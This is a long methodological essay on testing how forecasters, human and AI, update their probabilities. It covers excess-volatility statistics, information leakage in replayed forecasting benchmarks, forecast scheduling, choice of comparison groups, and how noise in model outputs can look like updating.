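Augenblick and Rabin measure the uncertainty in a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes between successive forecasts. Their central result is that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who keep revising their forecasts should, on average, become more certain.

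The proof needs only the martingale property. If a forecast goes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. This holds for each step, so it also holds for any series of steps. No uncertainty remains once a question has resolved, so the expected movement over the whole question, including the jump to the outcome, is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

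For example, the forecast that two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

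The expression (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so the test detects excessive movement when forecasts tend to return towards 50%. The same tendency appears in the regression as a negative slope. Because the changes are squared, movement depends on the path as well as the distance. Going from 10% to 20% in one step adds 0.01 to movement, while ten one-point steps add a total of 0.001.

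Excess volatility is the movement over a question minus the uncertainty in the first forecast. The Assad forecaster, who went from 25% to 45% to 9%, started with an uncertainty of 0.1875. The two updates add 0.04 and 0.1296 to the movement, and the jump to the outcome adds the rest.

| Outcome | Final jump, squared | Total movement | Excess volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.0081 | 0.1777 | −0.01 |
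| Yes | 0.8281 | 0.9977 | +0.81 |

The same forecasts look almost perfect if Assad stays in power and very volatile if he loses it. Neither number means much by itself, because events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 9% should happen about one time in eleven, and the rare large positive values should balance the many small negative ones.

A single stream is suspicious only if it moves an extreme amount. On a question that starts at 50%, a Bayesian's movement averages 0.25 and can't be negative, so it reaches 5 or more at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that the true 5% threshold is nearer 1.31, which a forecaster would pass by swinging between 20% and 80% four times. There is no similar threshold for too little movement in a single stream, because a Bayesian can become nearly certain through many tiny steps.

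With many streams, researchers can use an ordinary test of whether average excess volatility differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only if the streams' total movement is at least 3, which takes about 12 questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%. Even then, the test may miss real errors. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 50% and receive a series of signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in either direction. The table shows how often each test detected an error in 100 streams.

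| Forecaster's error | Movement test | Correlation with previous update | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats evidence as 0.85 times its strength | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Treats evidence as 1.2 times its strength | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives the earlier forecast 0.95 times its proper weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Gives the earlier forecast 1.2 times its proper weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is correct | 6% | 6% | 52% |

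Strength here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a forecaster who treats evidence as twice as strong as it is squares the ratio. With 10 streams, the movement test detected the forecaster who overreacted by a factor of 1.2 only 10% of the time. A small trial that finds no error is therefore weak evidence of good updating.

Excess movement can come from overreacting to new evidence or from giving too little weight to an earlier forecast, so measuring it doesn't identify which error occurred. Underweighting the earlier forecast can have a much larger effect. In another simulation, treating evidence as 1.25 times its strength produced 27% too much movement, while giving earlier forecasts 0.75 times their proper weight produced 144% too much.

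### How volatile human forecasters are

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to the Good Judgment Project's data from 2011 to 2014, which covered 3,408 forecasters and 291 events. They added the outcome to the end of each stream of forecasts and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. About 64% of forecasters moved too much. The tendency was fairly stable. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

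Without the outcomes, the excess was 32%, so poorly calibrated last forecasts can't be the whole explanation. But this version of the test is less reliable in a tournament where people choose when to report. If someone logs in only when the news makes an event more likely, their recorded updates will all be upward, even if they are rational. Adding the outcome corrects for this selective reporting.

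Atanasov and colleagues calculated excess volatility for each question and averaged it for each forecaster. They used the same median splits as in their accuracy analysis. Small-step updaters averaged 0.006, which was not quite distinguishable from zero (p = 0.06), and large-step updaters averaged 0.074. Frequent updaters averaged 0.024 and infrequent ones 0.044. On a question that starts at 20%, a Bayesian's movement averages 0.16, so an excess of 0.006 would be about 4% more movement than that, and 0.074 would be about 46% more.

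These figures almost certainly include the final jump to the outcome, although the paper doesn't state this. Participants made about one update per question, averaging 20 points, and a 20-point update adds only 0.04 to movement. A first forecast of 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so without the final jump the typical result would be well below zero, but all four averages are positive.

Including the jump from the last forecast to the outcome means that an overconfident first forecast can produce excess volatility even without any updates. Suppose someone forecasts 5% on questions where the event happens 20% of the time, and never updates. Their average movement is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.0475. Their excess volatility is 0.135, nearly twice the average for large-step updaters. For people who update about once per question, much of the excess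 could come from overconfident first forecasts.

That would help explain why these forecasters were too volatile even though slightly larger updates would have improved their last forecasts. A person who starts at 5% when 20% is right needs to move further, and also shows too much movement once the outcomes are known. The small-step updaters' near-zero figure is therefore good evidence that their forecasts were consistent with one another, but not that they judged the strength of each piece of news correctly.

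### Passing the tests without updating

A forecaster who always states a calibrated base rate and never updates passes these tests. Suppose the forecaster answers 30% to 100 questions, and 30 of them resolve yes. The average movement is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7. The regression has no updates before the outcome to test, and the jumps from forecast to outcome average zero.

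The tests can't distinguish ignoring evidence from never having received it. Augenblick and Rabin see some benefit in this, since a rational person can miss a news story. But it is a serious limitation for anyone choosing a forecaster, who must also measure accuracy. A forecaster who makes good use of the news will have a better Brier score than one who always says 30%.

Conversely, a forecaster can be well calibrated and still move too much. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and a forecaster gets a new signal every day for 20 days, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 for or against the event. If the forecaster uses only the latest signal, the forecasts switch between 25% and 75%. They are perfectly calibrated, because the event does happen 75% of the time after a favourable signal. But expected movement is about 2.0, eight times what it should be, because the forecaster ignores all the earlier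 signals.

A computer program can make a milder version of this mistake. Augenblick and Rabin tested the win probabilities that the baseball site Fangraphs calculates during games from how often teams in similar positions have won. Across 11,753 games, the probabilities moved 7% less than they should have. One possible explanation is that the program uses a detail in one forecast and drops it from the next. If teams that lead 2–0 always win, but teams that lead 2–1 win only 75% of the time, a program that looks only at the score will go from 100% to 75% when the other team scores. Both forecasts are calibrated for the score at the time, but they are inconsistent with each other because the second ignores that this team once led 2–0.

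The movement test also can't detect mistakes in updates that start from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. If a forecaster went from 50% to 75% on every question, the test would not detect the error until the outcomes came in, but a simple check for average drift would.

### When the forecast should fall without news

Many forecasts should change even when nothing seems to happen, because the event has less time to occur as the deadline approaches. Atanasov and colleagues classified 92% of the tournament's questions as ones where timing mattered, typically because the questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date.

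Suppose there is a 20% chance of a coup within 100 days, and that the risk on any day, given no coup so far, is constant. The chance of getting through all 100 days is 0.8, so the chance of getting through the last 50 is the square root of 0.8, or 0.894. After 50 quiet days the forecast should therefore be 10.6%. More generally, if the first forecast is p and a fraction f of the time remains, the forecast should be

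1 − (1 − p)^f.

After 90 quiet days this gives 2.2%. Reducing the forecast in proportion to the time left works reasonably well for unlikely events but badly for likely ones. A forecast that starts at 80% should be 55% at the halfway point, but proportional reduction gives 40%.

Such a steady decline is consistent with the martingale property, even though the forecast will probably be lower tomorrow, because the forecaster doesn't know that tomorrow will be quiet. A quiet day is weak evidence against a coup, so it lowers the forecast slightly. On the first day, there is a 0.22% chance of a coup, which would raise the forecast by 80 points, and a 99.78% chance of a quiet day, which would lower it by 0.18 points, so the expected change is zero. After 50 days, there is a 10.6% chance that the forecast has gone to 100% and an 89.4% chance that it stands at 10.6%, for an average of 20%.

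The property holds only across all the ways events could have gone. If a test includes only questions that ended in a no, correct forecasts will appear to drift downwards for no reason and to move far too little. A small test can have the same problem by chance. If 20 independent questions each have a 5% chance of a yes, there is a 36% chance that all of them end in a no.

A forecaster who re-enters 20% every day for 50 quiet days is underreacting, even though there has been no news. A spreadsheet using the formula above would make 100 tiny updates without any judgement, yet its update frequency and magnitude would make it look like an exceptional superforecaster. Small, frequent updates are evidence of skill at weighing news only if the passage of time doesn't fully explain them.

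The constant risk is also an assumption. If a coup is likely only around an election on day 80, the forecast should barely fall before the election and drop sharply if it passes without a coup.

### Weak and strong evidence

A forecaster's updates can be the right size on average even if most of them are too large or too small, because the errors can cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2024).

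In their first experiment, 500 people saw a card drawn from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. The decks had different proportions of diamonds and spades, which the researchers varied to make the card stronger or weaker evidence. Almost everyone updated in the right direction. But participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

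The researchers' best-fitting curve puts perceived strength at 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76. Starting from 50%, it implies the following forecasts.

| Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Forecast implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 88.3% |

In percentage points, the overreaction to weak signals is small and the underreaction to strong ones is large. But weak signals are far more common in daily news, and a forecaster who moves their forecast by nearly twice the correct amount every day will make a lot of unnecessary changes over time.

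Augenblick and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people can usually tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. People therefore tend to react moderately, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. In support of this, the pattern was more pronounced among people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking, and in earlier rounds, when participants had less practice. The pattern also helps explain why Edwards and others found people so conservative. In the earlier experiments of this type that Augenblick and colleagues cite, no single signal had a likelihood ratio below 1.5, so researchers had hardly looked at weak evidence.

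A second experiment found the same pattern when the two sides did not start out equally likely. In a third, more natural experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. The researchers compared their answers with estimates based on past games. A basket late in a close game is much stronger evidence about who will win than one early on. Fans treated first-quarter events as about 1.6 times as strong as the evidence they actually provided, and fourth-quarter events as less than two-thirds as strong.

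The researchers then looked for the pattern in markets, where people had more at stake. They couldn't calculate correct probabilities there, so they compared movement with the reduction in uncertainty, and used the time left as a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. Today's news is much better evidence of where share prices will be tomorrow than of where they will be in three months. In about 20 years of option prices on the S&P 500, a US share index, the implied probabilities moved too much when expiry was far off, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. Bets on some 260,000 sporting events showed the same broad pattern. Market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the experiments, but it shows the pattern isn't confined to people answering unfamiliar questions for small rewards.

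The betting data also show how an average can mislead. In their earlier paper, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement in sports betting prices was within about 5% of the correct amount overall, because early overreaction and late underreaction nearly cancelled out. A forecasting test that pools all updates could hide opposite errors in the same way, so it should at least separate updates made far from the deadline from those made close to it, and preferably also separate updates on weak evidence from those on strong evidence.

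The passage of time is a kind of weak evidence that may not fit the pattern. Augenblick and colleagues cite work by Giglio and Shue (2014) showing that people underreact to it, and suggest that people fail to notice it. Their theory applies only to evidence that people notice. A forecaster could therefore overreact to minor headlines and still fail to lower a forecast as a deadline approaches.

For these reasons, the average size of a forecaster's updates is a limited measure of whether they update correctly. For example, if a forecaster starts ten questions at 50% and receives one piece of evidence on each, nine might have a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which warrants a move of about 1 point, and the tenth a ratio of 10, which warrants a move of 41 points. The correct average is 5.2 points. A forecaster who moves 5 points every time has almost the same average, but moves about four times as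 far as warranted on nine questions and only about an eighth as far as warranted on the question with the strongest evidence.

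## Setting up the questions, the dated evidence and the comparison group

A test of updating needs questions that stay open long enough for news to arrive, a record of what a forecaster could have read on each date, a schedule for making forecasts, and other forecasts for comparison. All of these affect how large and frequent a system's updates appear, so a poor design can make a system that ignores news look skilled.

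### Live questions and replayed ones

A live test uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A replay uses resolved questions and gives the forecaster the evidence from each past date in turn.

A live test of a question that stays open for 100 days takes 100 days, and nobody can repeat it on a model released later. Each system also usually does its own searching, so a poor forecast may reflect poor search results rather than poor judgement. A replay produces scores immediately, and researchers can rerun it with one component changed.

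The main expense of a replay is computing time. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 for AI agents, which choose their own searches and other actions, and had them forecast 330 questions. One run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 prediction-market events and collected 3,188 forecasts from each model. GPT-5.5 cost about $5.85 per forecast, or about $18,600 in total, when it researched each one from scratch.

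The main danger in a replay is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. It can come from search results or from the model's training data.

### Leakage through search results

Most search services let users exclude pages published after a given date, but this doesn't work well because pages change while their dates stay the same. Goel and colleagues found an example when they tried the Brave search service. One question asked which country's skier would win silver in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics. On the simulated date of 30 January, the agent's search returned a wiki page dated 9 January that listed the medallists from the February race.

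Search rankings can also leak later information, even if every page is old. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022. The top results featured conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023. A search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the date.

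El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked nearly 400 resolved questions and found that date-filtered search results directly revealed the answer to 41% of them on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. They found leaks from rewritten pages, wrong dates, boxes of links to related stories, and the absence of information from pages.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved search results while questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi were still open, then compared them with what the same searches returned later. For 60 settled questions, it repeated two searches for each question's last forecast date, with and without the search services' date filters. A language model that knew the outcomes judged whether the results revealed them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, then made forecasts from the saved results,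 from two sets of filtered results, and from a third service's filtered results.

| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated, unfiltered | Same, with date filter | Brier score with date filter (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved while questions were open (Tavily) | 10% | – | 0.224 (no filter needed) |
| Tavily, after settlement | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, after settlement | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
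| Serper, after settlement | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, after settlement | 90% | No suitable filter | – |

The 10% for saved results is mostly judging errors and cases where the answer was already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold. Exa's filter removed pages it dated as too late but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

The scores of 0.080 and 0.224 were obtained with different search services, but that can't explain the gap. On results saved before settlement, Gemini scored about the same with Exa as with Tavily (0.213 and 0.218 across 144 questions). The market price scored 0.176 on those questions, so 0.080 is implausibly good. Serper's improvement over the saved results was not statistically significant.

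Leakage can also make updating look better than it is. If a page rewritten after the event appears on every replayed date, the system will start near the right answer and hardly move. This would resemble a superforecaster's accurate first forecasts, small updates and low excess volatility. If the page first appears halfway through the replay, the leak will look like a large, well-judged update.

### Saving the evidence in advance

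The safest solution is to save search results while the questions are still open. Tao and colleagues did this every two days for two weeks in September 2026, using four search services. They collected about 131,500 results for 150 questions and spent about $130. Saving results once would not have been enough, because 71% of the pages were new on a question's second collection date and more than 40% were new on every later date.

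This method also keeps pages that a date filter would discard. Only 36.8% of the saved documents had a publication date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day the researchers retrieved the page.

Its drawback is that the model being tested can't choose what to look for, because a separate model planned the searches during collection. The test therefore measures how well a system responds to evidence but not how well it finds it. The choice of search service also matters a great deal, because about four in five web addresses appeared in the results of only one of the four services. Two systems with different search services are therefore often updating on different evidence.

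FutureSim and Forecast-Dojo let agents search a frozen archive of news articles, Common Crawl News. FutureSim's version contains 7.36 million articles, and agents can search only those dated up to the simulated day. The model that helps rank the results finished training in mid-2025, so it can't favour articles that became important in 2026. Forecast-Dojo's version contains 18.8 million articles and dates most of them from information in the page itself, using the date of the archive's copy for the 13% that have no usable date. A publisher can rewrite an article without changing its date, so Ye and colleagues also had a model screen the evidence for leaks.

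News archives leave out some of the evidence that human forecasters use. Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's updates lagged slightly behind a prediction market, and suggest that this was partly because their archive had no social media posts. A model that updates late in such a test may therefore have responded quickly once the evidence appeared in its archive.

### Leakage through the model

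Frozen evidence doesn't help if the model's training data included the outcome. Researchers therefore can't simply rerun the Good Judgment Project's questions to compare models directly with the original superforecasters. Any current model's training data includes, for example, the news that Silvio Berlusconi resigned in November 2011.

Telling the model to forget the outcome is not a reliable solution. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested models with undisclosed training cutoffs on questions posted after October 2023, and told them to use only information available up to a stated date. They argue that measuring the change between two forecasts largely cancels out the model's prior knowledge. But a model that knows the outcome starts with a forecast close to it, so new evidence should change the forecast less. Evidence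 with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a forecast from 50% to 75%, but only from 95% to 98%. Prior knowledge of the outcome could therefore be mistaken for underreaction.

It is better to use questions that open after the model's training data end. Tao and colleagues rank only models released before their questions opened, and they also ask each model to forecast without any evidence. Without evidence, no model beat the 0.25 scored by always saying 50%, which suggests that the models had not memorised the outcomes. The same check found no sign of memorisation in GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released after the questions had resolved and whose training data reportedly ended in April 2026.

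### Who decides when to forecast

In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters decided when to return to a question. The more accurate ones returned more often, so tests of AI systems should ideally measure this habit too, but most don't.

In the main Metaculus bot tournaments, a bot can revise its forecast before a question closes, but it has almost no reason to because the window is only 90 minutes. According to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026), these tournaments "do not require updating". Metaculus offers prizes in another series, Market Pulse, to bots that keep updating for as long as a question is open. Forecasters in that series predict numbers such as prices by assigning probabilities to a range of possible values, so the size of their updates is hard to compare with the human figures for yes-or-no questions.

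In ForecastGym, every system forecasts each question on a fixed schedule, once every two days, which gives an average of 4.1 forecasts per question. A system that changed its number every time would have an update frequency of 4.1, twice the 2.0 of ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. With daily evidence, the figure would have been about 8. Update frequency is therefore a weak measure of a system's diligence here, because it depends largely on the schedule the designer chose. The schedule is still useful for comparing the size of updates, because every system responds to the same evidence at the same time.

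Forecast-Dojo instead chooses dates when something probably happened. Ye and colleagues set the number of forecasts at roughly the square root of the number of available days, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10. A question with 49 available days gets 7 forecasts, one for each week, made on the day with that week's highest score. The score gives a weight of 0.7 to the change in the market price and 0.3 to the total number of news articles published that day on any subject.

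Testing on days when the market jumped saves money by skipping days with little news, but it makes typical updates look larger, because a skilled forecaster should change a forecast more on those days than on an ordinary day. The average update on these dates is therefore not comparable with the 11 points that superforecasters averaged on dates they chose themselves. The test also provides little evidence about whether a system leaves its forecast unchanged when nothing has happened.

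In FutureSim, the agents decide which questions to revisit and when to move on to the next day, which makes it the closest setup to the human tournament. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models forecast on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the simulation, a failure that a fixed schedule would have hidden. They did this until Goel and colleagues added instructions encouraging them to update.

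But giving agents this freedom makes their updates harder to compare. In one experiment, every agent started from the same forecasts, but only 46 of the 330 questions had updates from all of them. Goel and colleagues suggest these questions probably had strong new evidence, so they are not a fair sample.

Instructions can also determine the update schedule indirectly. The researchers' own version of the agent software instructs agents to update only when they find specific new evidence, and to skip questions that have none. This makes sense for a question such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister. On a question about whether something will happen by a deadline, it would discourage agents from lowering their forecasts as time runs out.

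Researchers could run the same questions on two schedules, since a single schedule can't measure everything. The first would use fixed dates, to show how much each system changes its forecasts on the same evidence. The second would let each system choose its own dates within a limited budget, to show how well it times its checks for new evidence.

### Which questions to include

The evidence on superforecasters' habits comes from questions that stayed open for months and mostly concerned politics and economics. ForecastGym's questions all close within 14 days, and 109 of the 150 concern sport or culture, because over 90% of the candidate questions on both market platforms were about sport. Small updates may be much less appropriate for sport questions. FutureSim's topics are closer to the original tournament's, with 51% of its questions about international politics, diplomacy, conflict and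 war, and 23% about sport.

The test also needs enough questions about situations that change, or it will reward systems that rarely update. In the spring Metaculus tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved no, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

Researchers shouldn't balance yes and no outcomes by choosing questions according to how they ended, because that makes even perfect forecasts look biased. They can safely choose using information available at the start. Tao and colleagues exclude questions with a market price below 10% or above 90%, which leaves a fairly even split, with 46.5% of the settled questions ending in a yes. However, this also removes unlikely events, for which a forecaster should usually lower the probability slowly and occasionally raise it very sharply.

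Forecast-Dojo's filter is more of a problem because it uses the outcome. Ye and colleagues keep a question if the daily changes in the market's probability for the eventual outcome add up to at least 50 points, or if the net change towards that outcome is at least a fifth of the total. Suppose the probability goes from 60% to 65%, 55% and then 50%. The changes total 20 points and the market has moved away from the outcome, so the filter removes the question. If the probability had gone from 60% to 55%, 65% and then 70%, the changes would also total 20 points, but the filter would keep the question.

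On the remaining questions, following the market's movements will seem wiser than it was, and even a perfect Bayesian's forecasts may drift predictably towards the outcome. The effect may be modest, since this filter and a related one for almost certain questions together removed 45 of 423 candidates for the evaluation set. But researchers should allow for it when they apply the martingale test to the remaining questions.

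A good test also includes stretches with no relevant news, when the forecast should change only because time has passed. These stretches can reveal serious errors. When Goel and colleagues stopped adding articles to FutureSim, GPT-5.5 kept becoming more confident. Repeated stories are also useful because they can reveal whether a system counts the same news twice. ForecastGym merges near-duplicate results, which gives models cleaner evidence but makes this error harder to detect.

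A question should end when its answer becomes known, which may be long before the official date. Goel and colleagues rejected a question about which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. A model with web access concluded that the answer, Mexico, was already clear from public evidence in November 2025. A test using such a question would measure whether the system found the answer, but the test is meant to measure how the system handles uncertainty.

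### Outcomes and prices as references

The final outcome is the only reference that is certainly correct, but it is little help in judging a single update. Yuan and colleagues argue that scoring forecasts against the outcome penalises forecasters for being reasonably uncertain. This is true of individual questions but not of averages, because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities in the long run. However, the averages take a long time to become reliable.

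Suppose the evidence justifies moving from 60% to 70%, and a forecaster does so. If the event happens, the update improves their Brier score by 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. If it doesn't, the update worsens the score by 0.13. The average improvement is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, which is small compared with the variation between questions. The expected improvement would be twice its standard error only after about 340 such updates on independent questions.

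A market price provides a reference on every date, and traders have a financial incentive to be right. But they may know things that the AI system cannot find out. In one ForecastGym question about an album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week units. The market put a 99% probability on more than 50,000, and the album opened with 61,000. A system with a low forecast would have been wrong without ignoring its evidence.

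The way researchers record prices can also change the apparent size of updates. Forecast-Dojo uses the average price over each day. If a price jumps from 30% to 70% at noon, the daily averages might be 30%, 50% and 70%, which makes one 40-point update look like two 20-point updates. Researchers must also hide the price from the system, or it can copy the market's updates. ForecastGym withholds the 6.5% of results that show the price of the question's own market.

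### Why averages move less than people

A crowd average is also available on every date. Yuan and colleagues use Metaculus' community forecast on questions with at least 100 individual forecasts to approximate what a rational person would believe at the time. This average shows reasonably well which way opinion moved, but it is a poor guide to how far one forecaster should move.

If one forecaster moves up 20 points and another moves down 10, their average forecast rises by 5 points, although their individual updates average 15 points in size. Both may have responded to the same news, which warranted a rise of 5 points, with errors of 15 points in opposite directions that cancel in the average. In a crowd of 100 people with independent errors of this size, the average would usually move between 2 and 8 points, while individual members would still move by 10 or 20.

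Crowds also move gradually because people update at different times. Suppose 100 people are at 40% when important news arrives, and each moves to 60% on their next visit. If a different ten visit each day, the average rises by 2 points a day for ten days. Each person makes one 20-point update, but the average moves like the forecast of someone who makes small, frequent updates. The average also breaks the martingale property, because anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next rise.

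The Metaculus community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can stay the same even when individual forecasters change their forecasts. If five equally weighted forecasters are at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and the one at 60% moves to 90%, the median is still 40%.

For these reasons, researchers shouldn't expect a single AI stream to make updates as small as a crowd's. Goel and colleagues observed that Polymarket prices moved more smoothly than the forecasts from one run of an agent. Likewise, an AI system that averages several runs will look steadier than one person. A fair test compares one AI stream with one person's stream, or an average of ten AI streams with an average of ten people's.

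The crowd and the model also need to have seen similar evidence. Yuan and colleagues take a comment posted on a question, search news from the week before it, and choose the article most similar to the comment. The model forecasts as of the date the question was posted, then again after seeing the article's headline and a short extract. They compare its change with the crowd's change over the same period. But the crowd may have seen weeks of other news, so even a perfectly rational model would often move less than the crowd.

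They convert the crowd's probability for the correct answer into a confidence score with a formula that turns 50% into 0.5 and 90% into 0.7. A 40-point change in the crowd's probability therefore becomes a 0.2 change in the score, which is hard to compare with the size of a model's updates.

### What a matched human panel would need

Individual superforecasters are the best reference for the size and timing of updates, but their old forecasts are on questions covered in current models' training data. A fair comparison requires a new panel to forecast questions that open after that data ends.

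Metaculus' comparison between professional forecasters and bots has some of the right features. The organisers chose its questions at random from those the bots would receive, subject to some scheduling constraints, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. But the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so their updates were not independent. They also had three days for each question, which is far longer than the bots had but too short to observe how people follow a slow-moving event.

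A panel designed to study updating would need questions that stay open for months. Its members would forecast without seeing the market price or one another's forecasts. The organisers would record the time of every entry, including those that confirm an earlier forecast, and keep each person's forecasts separate instead of publishing only the average. They could also randomly assign some people to forecast on fixed dates and let the others choose when to forecast, which would provide a human comparison for each kind of AI test.

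The organisers would also have to decide what the human forecasters may read. Restricting them to the AI system's evidence would isolate differences in judgement, but it would prevent good forecasters from finding unusual sources that others miss. Letting them use the whole internet would test their full ability, but some of their advantage would then come from better information.

The panel would need many questions as well as many people. Ten people who updated as often as superforecasters would make about 4,000 updates on 100 questions, but with only 100 outcomes to score them against. If the organisers saved the evidence as it appeared, they could later replay it to other AI systems whose training data ended before the questions opened. Newer models will have the outcomes in their training data, so comparing them with people would require new questions and new human forecasts.

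## Collecting an AI system's forecasts and measuring its updates

After choosing the questions, saving the evidence and finding a comparison group, a tester has to collect probabilities from the AI system and use them to measure its updating. The main danger at this stage is mistaking noise for updating. A language model given the same evidence twice often produces two different probabilities, and the difference looks like an update. A noisy enough system will seem to make small, frequent updates like a superforecaster's, even if the news has no effect on its forecasts.

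### The response scale

The answer scale must have steps as small as the smallest update the tester wants to detect. Yuan and colleagues had models answer on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain") and converted the answers to probabilities. Neighbouring answers on such a scale are at least 10 percentage points apart, about the size of a superforecaster's average update, so the scale can't record a 3-point update.

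A coarse scale also distorts the updates it does record. Suppose a model's estimate rises by 3 percentage points and the model reports it to the nearest ten. The reported answer stays the same about 70% of the time and jumps by 10 points the other 30%. The average change is still 3 points, but the measured movement (the average squared change) is 0.003 instead of 0.0009, more than three times as large.

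In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and tell it that the sample answer of 0.75 only illustrates the format. Even on this scale, if a model only ever answers in multiples of 5%, its smallest possible update is 5 percentage points, so the tester should list the values a model actually uses before measuring its updates. Forecasts of unlikely events also need decimal places in the percentage, because a move from 0.6% to 1.4% more than doubles the odds, but both numbers round to 1%.

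Yuan and colleagues also asked models directly whether a news item should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best model's answers matched the direction of the crowd's change 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the researchers subtracted its earlier probability from its later one. They point out that subtracting two noisy estimates is unreliable. The coarse scale may also have contributed, because any difference between two answers counted as an update. The direct question is a useful supplement, but it doesn't measure the size of the update.

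Another of their methods infers the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. This is a poor substitute for asking the model how confident it is. The researchers note that the result is very sensitive to prompt length, so adding a news item could change the result simply by making the prompt longer.

Technical failures can also look like updates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that averages five runs per question and calculates that one failed run can lower an average of 95% by about 9 points. A drop of that size occurs if the failed run is counted as 50%. Averaging the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) instead reduces the drop to about 4 points. It is safer to record the failure as missing and repeat the request.

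### What the system knows about its earlier forecasts

The tester also has to decide what the system receives from earlier dates. In the main version of ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues give the model its previous probability, rationale and notes, which can hold up to eight pieces of evidence, six factors and four remarks on its reasoning. They instruct the model to weigh the previous forecast as one input among others, and not to anchor on it if the evidence now supports a different one. Other versions provide only the previous forecast and rationale, or nothing from earlier dates.

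Whether a model sees its earlier forecast affects the size of its updates, so a table of results is hard to interpret if it omits this detail. The prompt's wording may matter too, since a warning against anchoring could encourage larger changes. Seeing the earlier forecast also changes what a repeated forecast means. A person who re-enters 40% has looked at the old number and kept it, while a model that answers 40% twice without seeing its first answer has made two estimates that happen to agree.

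A sensible default is to test the system with whatever it would have in normal use, then run a second version without memory for comparison. Each forecast should have its own row in the data, listing the question, date, exact model version, prompt, evidence, any earlier forecast the system was shown, run number, full answer and the probability extracted from that answer. The tester adds the reference forecast and the outcome afterwards so that the system can't see them.

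### How noise imitates updating

Some noise arises because language models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely words. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.6, and Turtel and colleagues to 1.0. Systems that do their own searching vary for other reasons too. Alur, Stadie and colleagues found in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that single runs of their system were unstable. A run might miss a key piece of information, rely too heavily on the wrong base rate, or arrive at an outlying opinion by chance.

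The effect on excess volatility is easy to calculate. Suppose each reported probability equals the one the system would give on average for that evidence, plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The errors are independent of one another and of the outcome. Over T reports, they add to excess volatility in three places:

- Each of the T − 1 changes between reports contains two errors, which raise its expected square by 2s².
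- The jump from the last report to the outcome contains one error, which adds s².
- The uncertainty in the first report, r(1 − r), falls by s² on average because r is squared. Excess volatility subtracts this uncertainty, so it rises by s².

The total is 2(T − 1)s² + s² + s² = 2Ts².

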